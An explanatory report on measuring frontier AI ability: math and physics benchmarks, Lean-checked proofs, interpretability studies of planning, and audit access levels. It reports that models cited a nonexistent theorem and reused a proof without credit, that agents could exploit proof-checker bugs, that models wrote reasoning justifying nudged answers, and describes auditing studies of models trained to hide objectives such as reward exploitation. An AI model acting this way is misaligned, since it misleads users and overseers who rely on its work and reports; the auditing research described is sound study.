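Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. ProofCouncil, which mainly used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, passed one more problem than that model alone and cost 27 times as much. It might have passed another, but a technical fault stopped it from answering problem 6. Some verdicts were close, and Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* puts the best system's score at "six or seven" and ChatGPT's at "four to five".

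The referees agreed about most proofs and found errors that a less specialised reader could easily have missed. On problem 4, ChatGPT deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. On problem 5, ChatGPT cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", a mathematical term that allows exceptions. The organisers noted that a non-expert would have struggled to find that error.

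Originality was harder to grade. Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, in places copying its labels, and none gave him proper credit. The referees recognised this because they knew his paper well. On problem 1, two systems used ideas close to those of the mathematician Turetsky without citing him. The referees suspected borrowing but could not establish it from the proofs. OpenAI, unlike the referees, could search its training data for Turetsky's papers, but finding them would not prove that the model had used them.

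ProofCouncil also showed originality on problem 5, where it took a different approach from the human authors and proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated its proof essentially flawless.

### Errors in the answer key

Few tests of AI can use 30 referees. Most have a program compare the model's final answer with an answer key. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had reason to doubt such scores, because physicists who used AI in their work thought more highly of it than the published results suggested. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, they had specialists audit six physics benchmarks.

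They classified 308 apparent errors and attributed only 19 to the model, GPT-5.6-Sol. In 194 cases the question or the answer key was defective, and in 95 the grading program had rejected a correct answer. One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6), and the key gave √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the answer in the key, but the program awarded no marks.

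After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's scores rose sharply:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Questions before | Questions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 202 | 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50 | 49 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 70 | 54 |

These increases are not equally convincing. On HLE-Physics, the score rose from 47.3 per cent of 202 questions (about 96 correct) to 78.7 per cent of 116 (about 91 correct) because the auditors removed 86 questions as defective. They had looked for defects only among questions that the model had failed. Accepting the new score means trusting the auditors' judgement that the removed questions were unfair.

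CMT-Benchmark is better evidence, because the auditors kept all but one question and repaired 29 of them. They covered only 56 of CritPt's 70 problems and could not see the official answers, so they worked out their own. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6 per cent against those answers before anyone changed a question, which suggests that most of the original shortfall came from the grading.

Physicists who had simply used the models therefore had a more accurate view of them than the benchmarks gave. But experts also wrote the faulty questions in all three benchmarks. The high scores also apply only to questions with known answers. When Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-based agents several open problems in theoretical physics, the agents did not fully solve any of them.

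### What mathematicians expected

The research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished problems, in November 2024. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, expected the problems to resist AI for at least several years. Gowers thought the AI of the time was far from solving even one. In July 2025, Epoch added a harder set called Tier 4, on which the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version of Tier 4, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Within two years of the launch, AI had therefore solved harder problems than the ones Tao had expected to resist it for several years.

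Scores on a benchmark like this can rise suddenly. If its problems are about equally hard, a small improvement can take a system from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all. It is therefore hard to tell from a score of 5 per cent how close a system is to scoring 95 per cent.

FrontierMath's problems have known answers, but Adamczewski and Bloom also tested GPT-6 Astra on 68 open conjectures from Erdős problems, which Bloom had chosen as the hardest and most interesting. With one attempt and a $300 budget per conjecture, it settled 3 per cent of them, or about two. Four other systems settled none. The test may understate mathematical ability, because the systems had to write their proofs in a formal language. Still, a mathematician could have cited the FrontierMath score to call GPT-6 Astra nearly perfect at hard problems, or this score to call it nearly useless.

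Litt's forecast for the first round of First Proof was accurate for the models he could try. After the results were out, he said he had expected two or three clearly correct proofs from public models, which produced two. The laboratories' unreleased models did better than he expected.

The second round is a more careful test because contributors wrote down how hard their problems were before the systems tried them. Several said how long the proof had taken them or would take a good student.

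| Problem | Human effort | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (topology) | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1 (computability) | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4 (geometry) | Two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 10 (operator algebras) | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 5 (random processes) | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6 (lattices) | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |

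The easiest problems for people were also the easiest for AI, but on the harder ones, human effort poorly predicted whether AI would succeed. Two systems solved the problem that had taken its authors months, while none made much progress on Guth's problem.

Similarity to published work was a better guide. Schwartz had spent about four years, off and on, proving the theorem behind problem 2. He predicted that an AI system would have to either invent its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate it into a new setting. Three systems translated his paper into the new setting.

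Only the contributors of problem 8, Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, gave probabilities. They thought a sufficiently advanced system had a 60 to 70 per cent chance of finding the right answer and construction, and a 40 to 50 per cent chance of verifying it. No system passed. If each had an independent 40 per cent chance of success, all four would fail with probability

0.6^4 ≈ 0.13,

and the failures are less surprising than that because three of the systems relied mainly on the same model. Payne and Wang were right about where the difficulty lay. Three systems left serious gaps in the verification, and the fourth tried to prove something false.

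Laboratory staff could see unreleased models, but this did not guarantee better forecasts. In August 2026, someone at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture states that all the nontrivial zeros of a certain function lie on one line, and it implies very precise estimates of the number of primes up to a given number. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2 per cent of these zeros lie on the line, up from 41.6 per cent. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) calls the request an unreasonable challenge and says the company did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof.

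A little over three months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. The August forecast may still be literally true, since it concerned particular techniques, but it gave readers no reason to expect a proof that year. Alpöge had co-written a paper on the August result, so the company had expertise in the subject.

Rumours among outside mathematicians were worse. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert recalls hearing at a workshop for the second round that Anthropic was concentrating on business and code rather than mathematics. She reasoned more carefully about a problem of her own. Public models still failed at one step, but OpenAI was announcing results in that field so quickly that she expected AI to get past it. Reasoning from the pace of progress rather than the difficulty of the problem would also have worked better for FrontierMath.

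### A computer as the judge

Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of writing a conventional paper. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, so the proof did not need a panel of referees to establish that it was correct. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that it probably contains more Lean than people have ever written. Alpöge put the length at more than 250,000 pages, according to Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. A referee reading 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to finish it.

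Lean keeps the statement of a theorem separate from its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement, but it cannot tell whether the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This statement is false in Lean, although it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it. It is more dangerous to accidentally write a statement that is much easier to prove than the real theorem, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

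The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. They checked four things:

- Experts had carefully examined the formal statement, which belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's statement.
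- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal version of the hypothesis before the proof existed, so nobody needed to rely on Anthropic for the wording. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files passed.

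Using several checkers matters because a checker can have bugs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) says that AI agents have become very effective at finding these bugs, including in Lean's kernel. An AI system could in theory exploit one instead of proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

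Claude wrote most of con-leche, one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, under Breitner's close supervision. Claude also wrote a proof that con-leche cannot accept a false theorem, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. Checkers that other people had written also accepted the Riemann proof, so the result does not depend on Claude checking its own work. For the Riemann proof to be wrong, many separate programs would have to share the same fault. Their agreement is much stronger evidence than Anthropic's confidence or any mathematician's opinion.

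Even with machine checking, outside mathematicians still depend on an AI's maker in some ways. Anthropic asked the mathematician who writes the Xena blog to examine its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a much larger machine.

### What experts still have to judge

Many formal statements of theorems have had less scrutiny than Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. Xena found that in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw that the paper came with checked code could easily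 have thought that a computer had confirmed the main result.

Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of a large family of mathematical structures. The theorem's statement in Lean depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them.

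Mathematicians have difficulty judging the novelty of a proof they cannot read. Barreto and Price's solution to Erdős problem 728 also ended up as Lean code, and the software engineer Nat Sothanaphan wrote it up in ordinary mathematical language. Sothanaphan's *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains that the code gave confidence in the result but did not let readers judge how complex or new the argument was. The Riemann proof presents the same difficulty on a far larger scale. Two days after its release, Rubinstein posted a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses stated in classical terms but does not prove them. The Lean proof is complete, so this gap does not affect its correctness. But until someone explains those steps, mathematicians can only partly tell which ideas are new.

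Mathematicians also cannot use Lean to judge whether a theorem is worth proving. Bloom chose his 68 conjectures by asking whether a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal, and he calls the choice "very personal and subjective".

Tao has raised a wider objection to measuring ability by announced results. In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom summarise, he observed that laboratories announce successes but not failures, and often do not disclose how many attempts they made or what these cost. It is also unclear how much human mathematicians helped and how much of each solution was already in print. Perfect proof checking would not resolve these questions, and the laboratories hold most of the information needed to do so.

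When human and machine contributions are unclear, disputes over credit can follow, as happened with the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026, hours after the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about his interactions with OpenAI and his own progress with Alpöge. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean played a major role in both projects. Lean could confirm what each project had proved, but it could not resolve the dispute over credit.

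Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis is harder still to classify as a builder's or an expert user's. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes him as a serious number theorist who now works at Anthropic, so he was both an expert user of Claude and an employee of the company that makes it. Accounts of his role also differ. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated him without mentioning Claude, Rubinstein credits both him and Claude, and Breitner calls the proof AI-written. Alpöge says he discovered it "working with Claude".

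These descriptions imply different things about Claude's strategic depth. If Alpöge chose the route and Claude filled in the steps, most of the long-range planning was his. If Claude chose the route, the proof is among the best evidence so far that an AI system can plan a very long argument. Outsiders would need the full record of their exchanges, including failed attempts, to tell which description is closer to the truth. First Proof required entrants to agree to publish their systems' logs for much the same reason.

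## Can looking inside a system show how far ahead it plans?

A complete record of Alpöge's exchanges with Claude would show who proposed each step of the Riemann proof, but not how Claude's network arrived at the steps it proposed. Anthropic does not know this just from having built the network, because builders choose the architecture and what training rewards, but training determines what the network computes. So builders have to investigate it much as outsiders would, except that they can examine and alter its internal activity. Researchers call this work interpretability.

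### "It only predicts the next word"

People who doubt that these networks plan often argue that because a language model predicts only the next word and a chess network only the next move, neither can be planning further ahead.

An AI system may produce its output one step at a time, but that doesn't show that it fails to plan ahead. Deep Blue played one move at a time, but it searched many moves ahead before choosing each one.

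How a network was trained doesn't necessarily show whether it looks ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a Leela policy network that had learned from tree searches run by an earlier version. A network could do well at this task by looking ahead or by recognising enough patterns.

A more serious limit is that a network does the same amount of computation for every word or move. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes the planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati's objection that such a system "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". The Leela network has 15 layers, so it can't follow an arbitrarily long line of moves one step at a time, but that could be enough for a few steps. A language model also runs again for each new word and can build on what it has already written.

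Training may also do little to encourage planning in a language model. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that during ordinary training the model always continues from the real text, even after predicting a different word. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an accountant", the text supplies "an" and the mistake doesn't affect what follows. Planning could still help a little, because a model that had already selected "accountant" would predict "an" more often.

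Strong play doesn't prove that a network looks ahead. The DeepMind network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play chess without search solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, almost exactly as many as AlphaZero with its search. Only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions were in its training data, so memorisation can't explain the result. But the network might have learned from Stockfish's scores which moves tend to do well, without learning to calculate. The team's comparison of networks with different numbers of layers doesn't clearly point to lookahead either, because adding layers didn't always help. Sixteen layers did much better than two, but four did worse than two, solving only 40.5 per cent of the test puzzles, and 32 did no better than 16.

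### Probes and interventions

One of the two main ways researchers can find out more is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. For chess, a researcher runs the network on thousands of positions with known best continuations and records the activity at one layer as a long list of numbers. The researcher then trains the probe to predict something from those numbers, such as the move the player should make after the opponent's reply, and tests it on new positions.

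If a probe is accurate, the information is present in the network's activity, or at least the probe can work it out from that activity. Researchers can partly separate these two possibilities by training the same probe on a network whose internal numbers are random. If it does nearly as well, the probe is working out most of the answer itself.

Even if a probe finds information in a network, the network may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later numbers, but the model would not be planning them.

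In an intervention, researchers change a network's internal activity and watch the output to test whether the network uses the information in that activity. In activation patching, they take a chess position and make a slightly altered copy, perhaps with one pawn removed, in which a different move is best. They run the network on both positions, then run it on the original again, replacing the activity at one place in one layer with the activity from the altered copy. If the original best move becomes much less likely, the network was using information carried by the activity at that place. Researchers can also set part of the activity to zero (ablation) or push it in a chosen direction (steering).

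Interventions can also give misleading results. A strong intervention may affect the output directly without changing any plan, and an intervention may have no effect because the network holds the same information elsewhere.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner and colleagues used both methods on the Leela network, which keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

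In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. If the network chooses the knight move without looking ahead, the activity at h4 should matter little. In fact, it mattered a great deal, and the same was true across the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the square where White's second move would land lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average. The log odds of a probability p are

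ln(p / (1 − p)),

so a move that started at 50 per cent would fall to 13 per cent. For comparison, the team took the largest effect in each puzzle from any square outside the two White moves and the altered part of the board. These averaged 0.55, which would lower 50 per cent to about 37.

The team also found a component that carries information from the later move's square to the present move's square. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the square of White's second move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a random network.

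These results agree, which is good evidence that the network represents a later move and uses it to choose the current one. But the team had picked puzzles likely to need look-ahead, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the DeepMind network may have learned something similar, since its design and strength are comparable, but they did not test this.

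*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined longer lines. Counting each side's moves separately, Cruz found effects from the fifth move and weaker ones from the seventh, which seemed to be near the network's limit. The results depended heavily on the type of position, and in some puzzles the fifth move hardly mattered. Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with alternative lines. Disrupting the squares used by one line often made the network switch to the other, which suggests it had considered both.

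Cruz's figure of seven half-moves is the closest thing to a measurement of how far ahead a network looks when it plays without search. It isn't comparable to Deep Blue's search depth of about 12, because Deep Blue examined every line to that depth, while Cruz's figure comes from particular lines in selected puzzles.

The evidence is also weaker for the opponent's replies, which matter as much to strategic depth as the player's own later moves. Probes could partly read them, but patching their squares had little direct effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may have been obvious, or that hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look worse.

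These experiments show much more about how a network chooses a move than a good move does. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* uses the label "long-term planning" for a position in which one of the Leela team's networks finds a famous king walk by grandmaster Nigel Short. Finding the walk shows that the network rates it highly, but not that the network represents the later steps.

### Right moves that the network drops

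Look-ahead found inside a network does not necessarily determine the network's move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same Leela network would have chosen if its calculation had stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, stopping at a middle layer would have produced the winning move, but the final layers replaced it with another.

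The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. Nearly half ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests, they still found look-ahead, though the effects were somewhat smaller. The right move involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the final layers had learned a general preference for safe moves. To test this, they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then found the right move in 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. With the same change, on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 it had missed before and missed 129 it had solved. Puzzles favour bold moves, so this doesn't show that the change would help in ordinary games.

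In these positions, the network finds a mate in two in an earlier layer but loses it by the final layer and plays a different move. A chess player watching the game would reasonably conclude that it never found the mate, while an engineer who knew about its look-ahead would reasonably expect it to play the mate. Only someone who followed the calculation from layer to layer could explain why both were wrong. The full Leela program, which adds a search, finds the lost moves if it has enough time.

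### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Rhyming poems provide a similar test for language models, because the last word of a line has to rhyme with the line before. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for saying that a model plans. The model must have an internal representation that causes the later word, and that representation must also shape the words leading up to it. For example, a model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but that would meet only the first condition, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

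*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes the experiment that started this work. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model began the next line, they found internal signals for "rabbit" and "habit". The model then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Maar and colleagues, when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" signal, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed, so this example meets both conditions.

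The researchers also added a signal for a different word in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. But they found signals for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tool missed some or the model did not always plan. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the full experiment, because the model and the tool are private.

Others have run related tests on open models, with mixed results. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models. They averaged each model's activity over 85 lines ending in a target rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single point in a new poem. The models then used the target rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed at all. Maar and colleagues also removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word.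 It chose the original rhyme more often than chance would explain, so the second line had been leading up to it. They concluded that even models as small as a billion parameters plan.

Other experiments suggest a simpler process. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models usually began the second line of a rhyme with little planning and then, near the end, retrieved the rhyming sound from the first line. Steering could change the rhyme, but the new words in the middle of the line did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach. This suggests that Qwen-3 keeps track of the required sound but seldom builds the line around a specific rhyming word.

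Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found the clearest case of a model holding information it does not use. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets and could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they tested. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme. The other two kept relying on the last word of the first line, although Llama had more than twice as many parameters as Gemma.

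Jacopin studied four much smaller models and found no sign of a plan at the line break. Adding a word's signal there strongly affected the next word, but nothing later. In one Gemma model, the added word opened the line in 703 of 720 cases but did not change the rhyme at the end. Jacopin then replaced the model's entire activity at the line break, in case the first test had targeted the wrong signals, and the rhyme still hardly ever changed.

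| Models | Place of the intervention | Lines that took the new rhyme | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | 70% (ended in the chosen word) | Anthropic, as Jacopin reports |
| 23 open models | Last word of the first line, or line break | About as many as normally rhyme | Maar and colleagues |
| Qwen-3 14B | End of the first line | About 40% | Hanna and Ameisen |
| Gemma-3-27B | Line break | 63% | Ma and Rui |
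| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Line break | Almost none | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma 2 2B | Line break | 11 of 1,260, against 4 normally | Jacopin |

Some of the disagreement is about where in the model to look. Maar and colleagues steered the model at whichever point had the largest effect, and Ma and Rui report that this was mostly the last word of the first line. A model could store the rhyme sound there and use it only when needed, so steering at that point would work even if the model had no plan at the line break. The dispute over whether the middle of the line adapts to the rhyme is harder to resolve, because Maar's team measured this differently from Hanna and Ameisen.

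Planning over a word or two is better established. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen-3 14B continues with "an", and Hanna and Ameisen found signals for "accountant" already active. Switching them off made "an" less likely. Smaller models often wrote "a", but many of these errors disappeared when the researchers made the "accountant" signals five times stronger. This suggests the smaller models had part of the mechanism, although their answers alone didn't show this.

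Jacopin does not claim to refute Anthropic's result, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is much larger than the models in Jacopin's study. None of these experiments included the far stronger models of late 2026.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In each of these experiments, the researchers already knew what they were looking for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead searched AlphaZero for ideas that people had not yet named, then tested whether chess grandmasters could learn them.

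They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen with lines it had rejected. They looked for a direction v, with as few active components as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activity in the chosen line and z⁻ its activity in a rejected one. A concept that satisfies this is more strongly present in the line that AlphaZero preferred. For ideas that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.

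Most of the directions were useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them twice. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the relevant moves, training it on example positions and testing it on new ones. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The team then kept only those that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest and left fewer than two in a hundred of the original concepts.

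A direction could pass both filters without affecting AlphaZero's own moves, so the researchers checked their method on familiar chess themes. Strengthening the direction for a theme helped AlphaZero solve more puzzles on that theme, at least when the direction was a good fit.

Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800. Each first tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

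| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each phase | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 52 afterwards.

One puzzle shows what they were learning. The grandmaster chose the natural move, developing White's bishop to e3. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, lets Black chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The pawn on h6 weakens Black's king. In one later line, this lets White give up the queen for two lesser pieces and stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" after seeing the analysis. This player had solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before and solved two of four afterwards.

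Another concept involved valuing space over material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected its move in a later one, because Black could reply with a rook move to try to keep an extra pawn. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed there.

The scores are weaker evidence than the examples. The fourth player improved by one puzzle, and luck alone would typically change a score out of 16 by about two. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the final puzzles may have been easier than the first ones.

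Without a control group, we also can't tell how much of the gain came from the particular concepts. The players might have learned more generally that AlphaZero tends to play for space and puts less weight on material, or that the answer was rarely the natural move. A second group could have studied the same number of randomly chosen AlphaZero positions. The researchers did make this comparison with the student network, which improved much less on a concept after training on random positions. However, the grandmasters' scores may understate what they learned, because in the final phase they often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another.

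The study still found something that neither internal analysis nor chess expertise would easily have provided alone. AlphaZero has played far more games than anyone could review, and the internal analysis picked out a few positions worth showing to a grandmaster. Explaining the ideas in those positions then took chess knowledge. For instance, provoking a pawn move with a bishop is an old trick, but using it to prepare a slow queen sacrifice may be new. The main line in the bishop puzzle runs for 17 half-moves, but AlphaZero's network and search produced the plans together, so the study doesn't measure how far ahead the network itself looks.

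### Written reasoning

Most users can't examine a model's internal activity, but they can often read the reasoning it writes before its answer. Users of GPT-3 discovered that writing out steps improves the answers, but those steps may not accurately record how the model planned its solution.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes several experiments that count against this. In 2025, Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Another team studied open reasoning models and found that 30 to 60 per cent of their steps had "minimal causal impact" on answers to mathematical questions. Removing half the steps barely lowered the scores.

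These experiments change text rather than internal activity, but negative results call for the same caution. If a model states an intermediate result three times, removing one statement will change nothing, even though the model depends on the result.

Researchers at New York University reported in 2024 that rows of dots could work in place of written reasoning. Wei and colleagues had found that dots did not help the models they tested. Both results may be right, because Wei's team only changed the prompt, and a model could learn during training to use the extra computation the dots allow.

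Written reasoning can also hide a plan. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers nudged models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote explanations that justified those answers. The models seem to have settled on an answer first and then written steps leading to it, so someone who read only the steps would wrongly think the steps came first.

Kambhampati suspects that the written steps help mainly by making a model more likely to retrieve a suitable answer from its training, much as a person mumbles to jog their memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees and told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons "like a human would". He also dismissed experiments by Apple in which reasoning models failed on harder puzzles, saying that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the fault that caused the failures. Newer models may well be more reliable, but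 that would not show that the written steps produce their answers.

Outsiders would struggle to test this on the strongest models because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw reasoning. For the unit distance problem, OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with help from another OpenAI model. Mathematicians could check the proof, but they could not remove a step from the original reasoning to see whether the model would still have found the proof.

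## How much does inside access help testers?

The mathematicians who checked OpenAI's unit distance proof saw only a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning. A red-teamer working for an AI lab may see much more, or may have the same chat window as any customer.

### From the chat window to the training data

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access.

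| Access | What the tester gets | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test questions, and searches for prompts that cause failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each output | Searches guided by that information |
| De facto white-box | Permission to run any process on the model without copying it | Attacks using gradients, study of internal activity, fine-tuning |
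| White-box | The whole model, including its weights | The same techniques, plus a copy of the model |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, results of internal tests | Checks on how the developer built and tested the model |

Gradients measure how a small change in a prompt, or in the model's internal numbers, would change the output. A tester can use them to work out which words to alter to make a model misbehave, while a tester without inside access has to try one wording after another.

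Outside-the-box access can accompany any other kind of access. One example is knowing that GPT-4's training data included strong players' chess games. The researchers who trained a program to beat KataGo had roughly grey-box access, because they could get likely moves from its network but could not use its internal numbers.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that outputs alone are a poor basis for judging a system. Black-box testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they choose those that seem relevant and miss failures that only an unusual input triggers. They also can't study a system's parts separately, so if a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, they can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. A developer who knows the tests in advance can also train the model to answer them well without correcting the underlying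 fault.

In January 2024, the outside audits of leading models that were public knowledge were nevertheless black-box, sometimes with a short document describing the model.

Giving testers deeper access takes more work, exposes trade secrets and makes the model easier to steal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access carries fewer risks than deeper access, works on any kind of AI system and shows how the system would behave in practice. The paper does not settle when auditors need more. This doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues, since black-box access can be necessary without being enough.

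Casper and colleagues have a good answer to concerns about security. They argue that testers can use every white-box technique through a controlled connection that lets them run any process on a model but not copy its weights. Companies can also have testers work in secure rooms or bind them by contract, as other industries do with their auditors. Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an auditor who has read about a company's methods still knows them afterwards.

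None of this settles how much more testers find with deeper access. Researchers have tried to measure that by planting secrets in models and asking testers to find them.

### The hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting faults in how its answers were scored, then trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

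Three of the four teams succeeded, so skilled people can uncover a planted objective. But four teams are too few to estimate how often they would, because this result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent.

Four teams are also too few to compare kinds of access. Even if three teams with inside access succeeded and the one without it failed, chance could explain the result. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without access. Every team also studied a model that did have something hidden, so the result doesn't show how often the same methods would produce false alarms on a model that didn't.

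### A larger test with an AI investigator

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They made 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 secret behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to admit these behaviours when asked.

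The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 investigations per set. Each investigation ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tools | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
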